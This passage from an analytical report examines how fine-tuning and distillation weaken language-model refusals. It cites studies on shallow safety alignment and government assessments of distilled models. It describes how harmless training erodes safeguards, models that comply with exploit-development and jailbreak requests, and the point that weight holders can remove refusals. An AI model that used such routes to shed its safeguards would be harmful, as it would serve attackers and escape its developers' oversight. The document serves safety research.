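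The second term also limits how much the prompt can change any one action. If its KL divergence on a request is $K$ nats, the probability of deleting a held file can differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ between the two versions. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points, and guaranteeing a difference of less than one point requires a divergence below 0.0002 nats. A developer therefore has to test the model on held files and look-alikes with every prompt it will be used with, including no prompt.

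### Why harmless training can remove a refusal

Further training can weaken a rule without mentioning it. As Shang and colleagues recount, Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper, *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, that this kind of safety is shallow. Measurements by Chen and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues fit this view, since aligned and unaligned models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer.

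A constraint could survive later training better if the model can turn back at several points in a response, not just at the opening. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time because it opens with a refusal 99% of the time and complies otherwise. Later training on harmless examples, which all open helpfully, raises the log-odds of a helpful opening. If they rise by 3, the violation rate goes from 1% to 17%. Now suppose the model has three separate points at which it can turn back, each of which lets 21.5% of cases through, so the violation rate is again 1%. If the training shifts only the first point by the same amount, the rate rises to 3.9%. If it shifts all three equally, the rate rises to 61%, so the extra points help only when later training leaves them alone.

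The hold rule may be less exposed to further training in one respect. An assistant that already deletes ordinary invoices correctly has a small loss on more examples of the task, so training on them changes it little. But teaching it a new way of working, such as clearing a whole folder with one command, would change the step at which the rule operates.

### Later training on distilled small models

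Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took three small models that already refused many harmful requests and distilled a larger model from the same family into each. The training data were 15,000 ordinary instructions, and the loss gave equal weight to reference answers and to the teacher's probabilities. In one version, the training text included the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's in a chat. In the other, it was plain text. They always tested the students in chat format, on four collections of harmful requests. The table shows the two that drew the most unsafe answers:

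| Student | Test | Before | Distilled on plain text | Distilled in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The teachers had been trained to refuse harmful requests, yet learning ordinary tasks from them made the students less safe. Fine-tuning without distillation had a similar effect. When Gemma was trained on the reference answers alone in chat format, its rate of complying with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2%. Training on plain text reduced safety less, but it also improved task performance less. Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6 on plain text and to 30.2 in chat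 format.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. Their own follow-up on Llama and Gemma suggests instead that the effect depends on whether the two formats match. No rate rose by more than 2.3 points when one model read plain text and the other read chat format, and every larger rise came when both read the same format. Either way, a developer can't tell from the content of a training set whether it will weaken a constraint.

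The best evidence that a teacher can make a restraint last comes from Shang and colleagues, who used a teacher with safety built into its pretraining and tested its students before and after further training on school maths. The way the students copied the teacher mattered as much as the teacher itself:

| How SmolLM2 learned its restraint | Harmful requests answered, before maths training | After maths training |
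|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Same teacher, the teacher's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Same teacher, the student's own text | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Before the maths training, the last two students' refusals were indistinguishable. Shang and colleagues attribute the later difference to the source of the training text. When the student writes the text, the teacher corrects harmful continuations that the teacher itself would rarely produce, and the student's probability for harmful words fell much further in those places. This would make the restraint deeper in the sense of the calculation above. But the two versions also used opposite directions of KL divergence, so the source of the text may not be the whole explanation.

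When Shang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the maths data with harmful examples, the on-policy student gave unsafe answers to 51.0% of a different set of harmful questions, compared with 57.4% for the model with ordinary safety training. With a fifth replaced, the two rates were about equal, while the teacher's stayed at 23.2%.

The same method also worked for missing knowledge. A teacher that had never seen hazardous biology in pretraining passed this gap in knowledge to a student that had. The student scored 31.3% on hazardous biology questions, and 32.0% after maths training. With another method of removing knowledge, the score started lower, at 28.1%, but recovered to 36.3%.

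A developer who expects further training can also protect the constraint during it. Ruellan (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, with an added loss that kept each model's probabilities close to those of the original. This lowered the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 points on average but raised over-refusal by 5.1 points. Ruellan also found that whether a model keeps its internal refusal direction does not reliably predict whether it still refuses, so developers still need to test its behaviour after each round. Repairing a student afterwards is also uncertain, since preference training only partly succeeded on the incautious students of Tang and Yen.

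### Capability without the safeguards

In the cases so far, the developer wanted the smaller model to have the constraint. Companies that copy a competitor's model usually want its abilities. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models built by illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, but it reported no measurements of refusal in any copied model, and the evidence in its post is about the skills the copiers wanted.

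NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes similar allegations and lists the skills it says DeepSeek and Moonshot took, including legal work, writing, mathematics and software engineering. Neither list includes a safeguard. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denies the allegations.

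By mid-2026, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to the agencies' account in Help Net Security. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards of one Z.ai model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks in which it had to develop an exploit step by step as an agent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

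The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on a simulated company network. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. An earlier evaluation by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

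These results are consistent with Anthropic's claim but cannot establish it. No tester compared a model trained on copied answers with the same model trained without them, and each company decides how much safety training to add. The comparison with American models is also uneven. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' external filters, and the Chinese models without any, as someone running the weights privately would use them. A student cannot learn an external filter by matching the model's probabilities. CAISI adds that anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals, so its figures are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

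A commercial experiment supports the idea that a student doesn't learn its teacher's refusals when the training prompts don't touch on the refused topics. CTGT trained GPT-OSS-120B, an American model, on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to finance questions. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the teacher refused politically sensitive questions or answered them in China's favour. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the teacher answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the student answered that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a forum post, cgorlla reports that the student's answers to such questions stayed the same as its base model's. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has an interest in this result.

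Gudibande and colleagues' student models learned ChatGPT's tendency to abstain, but they trained on public chats, which probably contained far more refusals than a campaign to collect coding answers would. Suppose a chatbot declines one request in fifty in public conversations and one in 100,000 in such a campaign. Fifty thousand public chats would contain a thousand refusals. Sixteen million coding exchanges, the total in Anthropic's allegations, would contain 160, and a company looking for working code would have good reason to discard them. The remaining answers would teach the student almost nothing about when to refuse, and training on them could weaken the refusals it already had, as training on harmless instructions did in Budathoki and colleagues' student models.

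Including refusals is not sufficient either. In the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues, training on a teacher's replies to harmful prompts made students less safe. But a company that wants a restriction can ask the teacher for examples of it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. The prompts covered the situations where the restriction should apply, and the answers showed the behaviour DeepSeek apparently wanted.
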